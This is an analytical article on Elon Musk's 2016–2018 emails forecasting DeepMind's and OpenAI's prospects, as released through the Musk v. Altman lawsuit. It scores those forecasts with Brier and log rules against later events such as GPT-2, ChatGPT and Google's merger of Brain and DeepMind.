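# Elon Musk's emailed forecasts about DeepMind and OpenAI, 2016–2018

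## What did Musk write to OpenAI's leaders, and how did the emails become public?

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015 and was its co-chair until February 2018. Between 2016 and 2018 he emailed its leaders several times about their chances against DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Both laboratories were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of building AGI would probably pass one in ten within a few years. By December 2018 he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering beside DeepMind unless it changed drastically. The emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, in *Musk v. Altman*, and both sides used his correspondence against each other. He lost in May 2026. KTVU's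 *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the verdict of an advisory jury, which did not bind her, and dismissed his claims.

### The founders and their rival

OpenAI's founders set it up as a rival to Google. In late 2013 Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a phrase quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in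 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. On launch day Musk told the staff that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin" but that he liked the odds.

Musk sent most of the forecasts to fellow founders Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher who had come from Google. Andrej Karpathy, another member of the founding team, left in June 2017 when Musk hired him to direct Tesla's computer-vision work. Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, relayed messages between him and OpenAI. She later sat on OpenAI's board and then joined Musk's lawsuit as a plaintiff.

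The emails repeatedly mention Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis wrote to Musk, congratulating him on a rocket landing and telling him that making AI open source was no "panacea" for safety and might be "actually very dangerous". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted that message from the trial record with Hassabis's name, which earlier copies had blacked out.

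### Four releases

OpenAI (2024) published the first emails on 5 March 2024 in its post "OpenAI and Elon Musk". The company wanted to show that Musk had once favoured a for-profit OpenAI and had then dismissed its chances of success. A day later, Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) highlighted his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

On 14 November 2024 Musk's lawyers filed a larger batch of emails as exhibits. Their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) argued that Altman had sold Musk on a nonprofit that would be "a meaningful counterweight to Google's DeepMind" and had then betrayed it. OpenAI replied the next day by pointing reporters to its own collection and saying, "His prior emails continue to speak for themselves" (Insurance Journal, 2024). On 13 December it published a second post, "Elon Musk wanted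 an OpenAI for-profit" (OpenAI, 2024), which arranged emails and text messages on a timeline under the company's own headings.

The fourth release came with the trial. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required counsel to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. The order took the timing out of the parties' control and removed some redactions, but the parties still chose which exhibits to offer. An email that helped neither side had no obvious way to become public, so the forecasts we have are a selection made by two opponents in a lawsuit.

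Their wording is better established, since Musk's forecasts and figures match wherever two releases overlap. The copies do differ elsewhere. A September 2017 email from Brockman and Sutskever has "even the non-solicit agreement" in OpenAI's version and "given the non-solicit agreement" in the court's.

| Date of email | To | Copied to | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever | Brockman, Altman | OpenAI, December 2024 |
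| 22 February 2016 | Brockman | Altman | Toberoff and Parkkinen, November 2024 |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman, Sutskever, Altman | Zilis and one other | Toberoff and Parkkinen, November 2024; OpenAI, December 2024 |
| 1 February 2018 | Sutskever, Brockman | none shown | OpenAI, March 2024, in extract; Toberoff and Parkkinen, November 2024 |
| 26 December 2018 | Sutskever, Brockman | Altman, Zilis | OpenAI, March 2024, and OpenAI, December 2024, both with redactions; trial exhibit 853, 2026 |

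### 2016: DeepMind's chances

Musk sent the first forecast at 12:05 a.m. on 19 February 2016, under the subject line "Re: Followup thoughts". OpenAI's post does not include the message he was answering. He began by expressing surprise that AI researchers were taking so long "to figure out concepts", and suggested that linking a large number of neural networks might be much of the answer. He wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind", by which he evidently meant what people now call AGI, was going up every year. Perhaps it would not get past 50% "in 2 to 3 years", he wrote, but "it likely moves past 10%".

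He gave one reason for the figure, DeepMind's "resources", and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That preference matters when scoring the forecast, because it suggests his figure probably leans high. He then advised OpenAI to avoid hiring weak people in a rush, go after the best in the world, and produce something significant within six to nine months so that talented researchers would take notice.

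OpenAI blacked out passages directly before the forecast and at the end of the email, and Musk may have given more of his reasoning in them. The company also placed the email under a heading about early 2017 and the need for billions of dollars of computing power, although the email was written a year earlier and is about something else. Sutskever's reply, sent ten hours after Musk's message, conflicts with that heading. He gave no probability of his own but told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role". He added that solving "concepts" would not be enough, because machines also had to learn without labelled examples and carry what they learned from one task to another.

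Three days later, on 22 February, Musk told Brockman to raise OpenAI's first round of job offers. Brockman had asked how high they should go. New recruits were getting a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one of the people he wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Musk wrote that without the best people in the world, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) quoted another line from the email when the court filings came out: "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." Musk feared what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and thought the company was "obviously making major progress".

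The email gives no date or percentage, so little in it can be scored as a forecast. It still shows that Musk was agreeing to spend more and that he treated the race as one OpenAI could win by hiring well.

By December 2016 Musk was less sure. He emailed associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he worried OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He thought making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because people there felt less urgency. The Verge lists that email as exhibit 559. From then on, his forecasts were mostly about OpenAI's prospects and no longer about when DeepMind would succeed.

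### 2018: OpenAI's chances

On the afternoon of 31 January 2018, Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk charts of the number of papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, and the strongest universities between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called the count "an imperfect measure". Forty-two minutes later, Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders and wrote that "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He warned that without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would become irrelevant.

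The rest of the email is about what that action should be. OpenAI had been considering an initial coin offering (ICO), which raises money by selling a new cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to back one. The only two paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, "perhaps both simultaneously". He also said that his involvement would "drop to near zero" unless "we fix things".

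Brockman replied that night. He agreed that OpenAI "must change trajectory", but wanted to do so by expanding it. He said that he and Sutskever could already convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He also asked Musk to grade OpenAI's work relative to its resources and offered his own assessment, counting just two major demonstrations of working systems over five years: DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota. OpenAI published this reply in December 2024. The exhibits that Musk's lawyers had filed a month earlier included the warning but not the reply.

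Shortly before midnight Karpathy sent Musk another, longer email, arguing that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach the scale needed to compete with Google, then an $800 billion company. The most promising option he saw was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m. on 1 February and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought that even with Tesla the chance of being a counterweight was "small", but not zero.

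Fourteen hours earlier, Musk had still counted an expansion of OpenAI as one of his two paths, but now he had dropped it. When OpenAI quoted the passage in March 2024, it used an ellipsis after "exactly right" that left out, among other words, "in my and Andrej's opinion". Those words soften the claim a little and show that Musk was presenting it as a view he shared with Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work.

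Musk left OpenAI later that month. According to OpenAI, he left "saying that our probability of success was 0", though the company cited no email for the remark. The closest statement in his own words is less absolute. In a February 2018 text message to Zilis, exhibit 761 at the trial, he wrote that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla. In November he gave a similar explanation to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI "could muster the resources" to balance Google and hoped that Tesla had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

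Musk sent his best-known email at the end of that year. On 17 December Altman had sent him a cheerful progress report covering a final Dota tournament, demonstrations with a robot hand, fast progress on language, and a pending deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He also reported that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. "Sounds good," Musk answered. Nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". The wording suggests that they had heard something similar before, which lends some support to OpenAI's account of February.

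Musk wrote that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", his "probability assessment of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind/Google" was "0%. Not 1%." Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he said, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared it to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he called "hopelessly behind SpaceX and getting worse", and said Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. He ended the email by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

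Musk wrote that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of" "Demis". The name is blacked out in the version that OpenAI published but visible in the trial exhibit. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* noted that the link that follows went to a New York Times article about AlphaZero's success at chess. Beneath the link, Musk wrote, "And they are doing a lot more than this," a line missing from OpenAI's December post.

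The exhibit also includes the exchange that followed, which that post leaves out. Altman asked for a meeting to discuss how to raise the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a way to raise the capital but was not executing fast enough, and he assured Musk that "None of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk replied that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google and will only get further behind", and repeated his rule from February 2016 to "always overestimate competitors". This second message lacks the famous email's condition, "without a dramatic change", so read alone it is an unconditional prediction of decline and is harder to defend. The two men agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week.

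### How to score a forecast

Several of these statements are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a stated condition holds. Nobody can score one unless the condition holds. For example, "If the train is late, Anna will miss her flight" is neither right nor wrong if the train is on time.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are rules, ideally fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. In a June 2017 email, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would "solve" the one-against-one version of Dota within a month. A month later, the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, but opponents who played strangely could still exploit it. A month after that, it beat the world's best players. Sutskever had not said what "solve" meant, and whether he was on time depends on the definition. Musk also did not say what would count as "a deep mind" or as "relevant".

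Once the outcome is known, two common formulas can score a probability forecast. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecaster gets −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if it rains, and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it does not. Again, lower is better, but the log score has no upper limit.

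Musk's "Not 1%" makes little difference under the Brier score but can make an infinite one under the log score. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0% gets 1. Their log scores are about 4.6 and infinity, and no number of good forecasts elsewhere can average away an infinite penalty. If the event does not happen, forecasting 0% instead of 1% improves the log score by only about 0.01.

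## How good was his estimate of DeepMind's chances and lead?

Musk's February 2016 estimate of DeepMind's chances was probably too high. DeepMind did not build AGI in the two or three years he wrote about, although a single miss shows very little about a forecaster's skill. His belief that DeepMind was far ahead of OpenAI was better supported. Google led on nearly every measure available at the time, but much of its advantage in computing power belonged to Google Brain, its other main AI research group until 2023, rather than DeepMind.

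### Two readings of one sentence

Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating AGI was rising every year, and that in two to three years it would likely pass 10% but perhaps not 50%. He may have meant that DeepMind had a 10 to 50% chance of building AGI by early 2019, or that by then its chance of *ever* building AGI would be in that range.

The wording fits the "ever" reading slightly better, since Musk describes a probability that changes. But nobody can score a forecast read that way, because people can't observe probabilities directly and "ever" has no deadline. At most, someone could check whether Musk's own estimate rose. It seems to have risen, since by December 2018 he thought humanity's future was in Demis Hassabis's hands.

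The "ever" reading is also hard to reconcile with the logic of probability. A consistent forecaster's probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, because if they expect encouraging evidence, they should raise their figure now. So if Musk thought DeepMind's chance of ever succeeding would more likely than not pass 10%, his figure in 2016 should already have been above 5%. The reading with a deadline avoids this problem, since the chance of something happening by a given date grows as the date gets later. Musk was writing at five past midnight and may not have had either version clearly in mind.

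### The score

If Musk's estimate is read as having a deadline of February 2019, DeepMind did not reach AGI in time by his own definition. Testifying in 2026, he described AGI as AI that is "as smart as any human" and said that "we are getting close to that point", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Musk gave a range, so each end of it has its own score. At 10%, the Brier score is 0.1², or 0.01, and the log score is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The table also includes a 1% forecast for comparison.

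| Chance given to AGI by early 2019 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The low end looks good, but the high end looks poor. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so at the high end Musk did no better than someone who knew nothing and guessed 50%.

The absence of AGI is only weak evidence that the 1% forecaster understood AI much better than Musk did. That forecaster gave a probability of 0.99 to what happened and Musk, at 10%, gave it 0.90, so the outcome favours the 1% forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now put about 52% on the 1% forecaster being the better guide. To reach odds of 10 to 1, they would need about 24 independent questions like this one, all ending the same way. Even if Musk had said 50%, the outcome would have favoured the 1% forecaster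 by only about 2 to 1.

If DeepMind had succeeded, the same arithmetic would have favoured Musk's 10% over the rival's 1% by 10 to 1. A single three-year period without success favours the 1% much less strongly.

### A belief or a safety margin?

Musk's own rule about overestimating competitors is a better reason to doubt the figure. The rule is sensible enough for running a laboratory, because OpenAI might lose the race if it underestimated DeepMind, while overestimating DeepMind would waste some money on salaries.

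This is a bad rule for stating probabilities because it pushes every figure in the same direction by an unknown amount. If Musk privately put the chance at 5%, the rule could have led him to write 10% or 30%, so readers can't infer his belief from the email. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for a heavier load than they expect, and the design load shouldn't be judged as a forecast of traffic.

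Musk introduced the rule with the words "In any event", which suggests he did not think much depended on the number. He advised OpenAI to look harder for the best people and work with more urgency, and that advice would have been the same at 10% or 50%. The figure is best read as a planning assumption that he believed to some degree. A Brier score treats it as a calibrated probability, one that matches how often such things happen, but Musk gave no sign that he was aiming for that.

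### Sutskever's doubts, and then his optimism

Sutskever was more cautious in his reply that morning, which OpenAI has published. He wrote that AI still lacked key ideas and that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He gave no number to score, but his reply implied a lower chance than Musk's. It also cast doubt on the one reason Musk had offered, DeepMind's resources, because money buys computers more reliably than it buys ideas.

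Sutskever sounded quite different seventeen months later, on 12 July 2017, when he told Musk and Greg Brockman that several key ideas were still missing but that fast enough hardware would lead researchers to them. He expected deep-learning hardware to speed up tenfold a year for the next four to five years, a total increase of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He wrote that "in as little as four years" a single overnight experiment would use so much computing that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, so his earliest dates for AGI fell between 2023 and 2025.

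"An actual chance" is too vague to score, but his shorter-term forecasts are easier to judge. He wrote that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. He also expected convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. By July 2020, robotics was nowhere near solved. AI had not proved such a theorem or consistently won programming competitions, though it has since done both. His chatbot forecast was arguably right, because OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in June 2020, could keep up a plausible conversation.

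His shortest-term forecasts were no more accurate. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make an AI system misclassify them. Researchers still had no complete solution years later. A month earlier he had said that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or roll a pair of Chinese balls. In December 2018, a year after that deadline, Sam Altman's update to Musk still listed demonstrations of all three as plans for the next quarter.

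Musk's 10% looks restrained compared with these forecasts. If Sutskever's "will" meant 95%, his forecast about adversarial examples alone gets a Brier score of about 0.90, which is ninety times Musk's score at the low end of his range and more than three times Musk's score at the high end. Sutskever was overconfident even though he knew far more about neural networks than Musk did. He was also making a request in the July email, which argued for expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that laboratories use to train neural networks.

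### DeepMind's results

In another email from 2016, Musk wrote that he felt "they are playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play on a miniature football field. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* named Sutskever as the recipient. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* quoted the line together with Musk's alarm about a dinner with Hassabis, so "they" almost certainly means DeepMind.

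DeepMind's results over the next three years support Musk's estimate. Nineteen days after he sent it, DeepMind's program AlphaGo began a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and won four games to one. Musk had some warning, since DeepMind had announced in January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and then beat the leading programs. A year later DeepMind competed for the first time in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins, and won with AlphaFold. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work, as PC Gamer noted. Musk was therefore right when he linked to an article about AlphaZero on 26 December 2018 and added that DeepMind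 was doing "a lot more than this".

None of this brought AGI within reach by early 2019. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that carrying skills from one task to another was one of the problems still unsolved. DeepMind could be well ahead of every rival and still be far from AGI, but in his emails Musk tends to conflate its lead with its closeness to AGI.

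Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher in those years, called most of what Musk and the others wrote about the company "absolute rubbish" and said, in a statement The Decoder quoted, that its staff were "simply scientists". He was objecting to how the emails portrayed DeepMind's motives and did not address its lead.

### Computers and money

In his July 2017 email, Sutskever also estimated how many GPUs each laboratory had. He put Google Brain at about 100,000 and Facebook's AI laboratory at 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He gave no total for DeepMind, but said it allotted 50 to each researcher for what he called "question asking" and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. He had also heard that when people at Brain ran neural networks, they used up the quotas of everyone at DeepMind.

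These are a competitor's guesses, partly based on hearsay, though Sutskever had worked at Google and was better placed than most to make them. If they are even roughly right, Brain had more than 150 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, and DeepMind in effect relied on Google's machines. Musk usually wrote as though the danger was Hassabis and his laboratory, but the hardware suggests that it was Google as a whole.

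The gap also mattered more in 2017 than it had when Musk first pointed to DeepMind's resources. In June, Sutskever told him that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once without making any single one faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment. Sutskever estimated that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In February 2016 he had told Musk that clusters were less important than ideas, but by mid-2017 he had largely adopted Musk's view.

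Catching up on chips would have been expensive but conceivable. Sutskever expected the 4,400 extra GPUs to cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 each. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would have cost roughly $270 million, not including electricity, buildings and staff.

Those people were the larger expense. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, emailed Musk an estimate that DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 were around $250 million, excluding computing, and guessed that they might since have doubled. His email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of published correspondence. OpenAI's tax returns, which The Verge summarised from the trial exhibits, list total revenue of around $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. Comparing one organisation's costs with another's income is rough, but the 2016 figures differ by a factor of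 nearly twenty, so even a large error would still leave a wide gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $20 billion in profit that year and could easily afford DeepMind.

Google's rivals agreed that it was ahead. In pre-trial testimony, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted a lawyer's description of Google as "by far the dominant player" in machine learning around 2015. In October 2020 Altman told Musk there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", but he was defending OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, so he had reason to exaggerate OpenAI's need for money.

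Musk overstated Google's advantage when he said in court that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Facebook also had a large cluster, and OpenAI had hired Sutskever away from Google.

### Counting papers

The evidence Musk forwarded to OpenAI in January 2018, with his warning of "certain failure", was weaker than any of this. Karpathy's chart of ICLR papers counted every submission, including rejected ones. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT together submitted about as many papers as Google's 83, or more. Karpathy did not say in his message whether Google's total included DeepMind's papers, but he did warn that some companies might not make publishing a priority.

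Brockman replied that OpenAI was one of them. "We don't encourage paper writing," he wrote, and he expected, without giving figures, that OpenAI would have the most accepted papers in the field per person submitting. Still, his main objection was fair, because a count of submissions largely measures how many researchers an organisation has and how much it encourages them to publish. Musk could reasonably conclude from the chart that Google was big, but not that OpenAI was bound to fail.

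Brockman preferred to count working systems, and he listed two major demonstrations, one from each laboratory: DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot. Treating them as equal was generous to OpenAI, because its bot played a simplified, one-against-one version of a team game, while AlphaZero had mastered three complete games. He also listed eight research breakthroughs that practitioners admired. Two came from DeepMind and none from OpenAI, although people who had since joined OpenAI were behind three of the eight.

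His list left out the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in June 2017 and that OpenAI would use for its GPT models. Karpathy did not mention it either. In his email to Musk he warned about the opposite case, in which Google would benefit from OpenAI's research. He thought that by publishing, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale.

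## Was he wrong to give OpenAI a 0% chance?

Musk was wrong, judged by the email's own figures. He gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant to Google without a dramatic change, and wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI had raised only about $3 billion in total by November 2022, when it released ChatGPT and alarmed Google. If "dramatic change" means any large injection of money, the forecast no longer applied once Microsoft invested $1 billion, seven months after the email. Musk's belief that OpenAI would eventually need billions a year has held up much better than his 0% forecast.

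### Three claims and a missing definition

In his email of 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a conditional 0% chance of being "relevant", but he set no deadline and did not define the word. He also wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately.

A forecast that something has no chance of happening needs a deadline, because otherwise it can never be confirmed. Five years seems fair, given that Musk wanted the money "immediately". A reasonable test of whether OpenAI became "relevant to DeepMind/Google", as he put it, is whether any OpenAI system led Google to change its products or organisation. This test relies on Google's actions rather than commentators' opinions of OpenAI.

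A much easier test would be whether rival technologists took OpenAI seriously, and they did within months. In a 2019 email that Fortune (2024) reported, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said he had made a mistake in being "highly dismissive" of the leading laboratories' work. He ranked OpenAI's ambition alongside that of DeepMind and Google Brain. Being as likely as Google to build AGI first would be a much harder test, and people still disagree about whether OpenAI met it.

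### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In his December 2018 update to Musk, which OpenAI published, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's language models would write short stories and hold a good dialogue within the next year. On 14 February 2019, seven weeks after Musk's email, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages and could write passable short stories. OpenAI took nearly four years to produce a good dialogue bot.

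GPT-2 is the best evidence of what OpenAI could do before its funding or structure changed, and it fails the test because Google did not visibly change course in response. Sebastian Mallaby, author of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, wrote that GPT-2 could barely count to five and was impressive in the way a four-year-old is. He compared its successor to a nine-year-old. *Book review*, which quotes the comparison, suggests he may have picked the most impressive answers.

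That successor, GPT-3, came out in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brockman called it OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable" in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). Software developers noticed, but Google still had no obvious reason to reorganise.

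ChatGPT made OpenAI relevant about four years after Musk's email, with a year to spare. After the chatbot's release on 30 November 2022, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned his team that ChatGPT could threaten the search engine, according to The Times of India's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Five weeks later, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, having run them separately for nine years. Google might have merged them at some point anyway, but the merger and the code red together are enough to show that OpenAI had become relevant.

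Musk's unconditional follow-up, that OpenAI would "only get further behind", was wrong by the end of 2022 at the latest.

### Why Google's resources did not settle the matter

OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year after Google's researchers published the design. Andrej Karpathy had feared the reverse, that Google would copy OpenAI's advances, in an email that Musk called "exactly right". Karpathy was right that advances were "inert" without scale, but he wrongly assumed that the company with the most computers would be the one to scale up the right idea.

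OpenAI also needed only enough computers for one very large training run, not as many as Google had. Sutskever had made nearly this argument to Musk in 2017, when he attributed almost all progress to running big experiments quickly. Google had far more processors but had to share them among many teams, while OpenAI could concentrate its own on a few models. Competing was still expensive, but it cost far less than matching Google's computing capacity.

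The laboratories also made different choices about what to build. DeepMind had done extremely well with games and never saw large language models as the one path to AGI, and ChatGPT left it "blindsided", according to Books Mandala's description of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. OpenAI had similar interests in 2018, when Altman's December update covered Dota and robot hands before language. But it kept making its language models bigger, and when they kept improving, it shifted its effort to them. The essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* argues that the two laboratories were closer in size than many people realised and that each had a technology giant funding it. If so, money explains little about why only OpenAI built GPT-3.

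Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. It had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. A chatbot that gives direct answers competes with Google's search pages, which earn money from advertising, while OpenAI had no search business to protect.

### What OpenAI raised and spent

The nonprofit's tax filings cover most of OpenAI's money in 2018 and very little of it later. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, which limited early investors' returns to 100 times their investment. This company soon held most of the funds and staff, and it did not publish accounts.

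Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page of statistics drawn from the filings, lists the nonprofit in the $25–50 million size band for 2018, with spending about 3% above income. The nonprofit's figures for 2019 and 2020 below also come from Siviq. Its 2021 figures come from Intellispect, and the contributions for 2022 and 2023 come from a tax return OpenAI filed.

| Year | Money coming in | Known spending | Main language models |
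|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nonprofit: $25–50 million size band | Nonprofit: about 3% more than income | GPT (June) |
| 2019 | Nonprofit: $31.9 million. Company: first round (March, size undisclosed); Microsoft, $1 billion (July) | Nonprofit: $3.3 million | GPT-2 (February) |
| 2020 | Nonprofit: $3.5 million | Nonprofit: $13.0 million | GPT-3 (June) |
| 2021 | Nonprofit: $11,700. Company: Microsoft, about $2 billion | Nonprofit: $1.4 million | Codex (August) |
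| 2022 | Nonprofit: $1,611 in contributions | Company: about $540 million (projected) | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | Nonprofit: $5.0 million in contributions. Company: Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion (January) | Not public | GPT-4 (March) |

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 to 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Microsoft announced the largest investment, reportedly $10 billion, two months after ChatGPT came out, which leaves about $3 billion for its earlier investments.

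These sums don't support "billions per year immediately". By the time GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI had received roughly $135 million in donations, an undisclosed amount from the new company's first funding round, and a $1 billion commitment from Microsoft that it had not necessarily spent. Between Musk's email and the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft's money averaged less than $800 million a year. Internal figures that leaked in early 2023 projected that OpenAI would spend about $540 million in 2022, mostly on computing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before Microsoft's largest investment.

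Musk's weaker claim, that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough, has held up better. OpenAI had raised several times that before it became a threat to Google. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have done with less money, but GPT-2 is roughly as far as it got on donations, and it trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied.

### Did the dramatic change happen?

In the seven months after the email, OpenAI created the capped-profit company, made Altman chief executive, and secured from one investor about seven times what its donors had ever given. In ordinary English, that is a dramatic change in resources. On this reading, the 0% forecast is void because it assumed no such change, and only the claims about money remain to be judged.

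But Musk had asked for billions of dollars a year. A $1 billion investment spread over two or three years comes to several hundred million a year, so by his figures the condition wasn't met until at least 2023, and OpenAI became relevant anyway. This is the more natural reading, because his sentence about billions a year comes straight after the forecast and explains it. He also asked for a change in execution, which is harder to measure. OpenAI did shift from games and robots towards language, although the work that led to ChatGPT was already under way when he wrote.

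If the condition failed, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log score. A forecast of 1% would have made the log score finite but barely improved the Brier score. A forecast of 10% would have received a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3.

Either way, the email never stated OpenAI's overall chance of success. That chance depends on how likely the change was:

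P(relevant) = P(change) × P(relevant if change) + P(no change) × P(relevant if no change)

Musk's 0% applied only to OpenAI's chance of success without the money. If he thought OpenAI had a 30% chance of getting the money and a 20% chance of success once it had it, his overall figure would have been 6%. He had good reason to think OpenAI might get it. Shivon Zilis told him in March 2018 that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a capped return, and in April that Altman wanted to close a first round within weeks. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By December Musk also knew of the pending Microsoft deal. Altman estimated that OpenAI had enough money for two years, which would have kept it open until GPT-3.

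### Did the money have to come from Tesla?

In January 2018 Karpathy compared several ways of paying for the research. He expected a for-profit OpenAI to attract a lot of investment. But he thought that building a product from scratch would take a long time and "steal focus" from research, and that investors might push the laboratory in the wrong direction. He doubted that a company such as Apple or Amazon would work as a parent because of "incompatible company DNA". The remaining option was Tesla, his own employer. In his plan, OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two to three years, and the extra sales of cars and trucks would pay for AI research. He saw no other option that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

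Karpathy did not mention Microsoft, although it was already a supplier with an interest in OpenAI. In September 2016 Altman had sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million. About five hours before Musk called Tesla the only path, Brockman had also told him that investors had a "very large appetite" for OpenAI.

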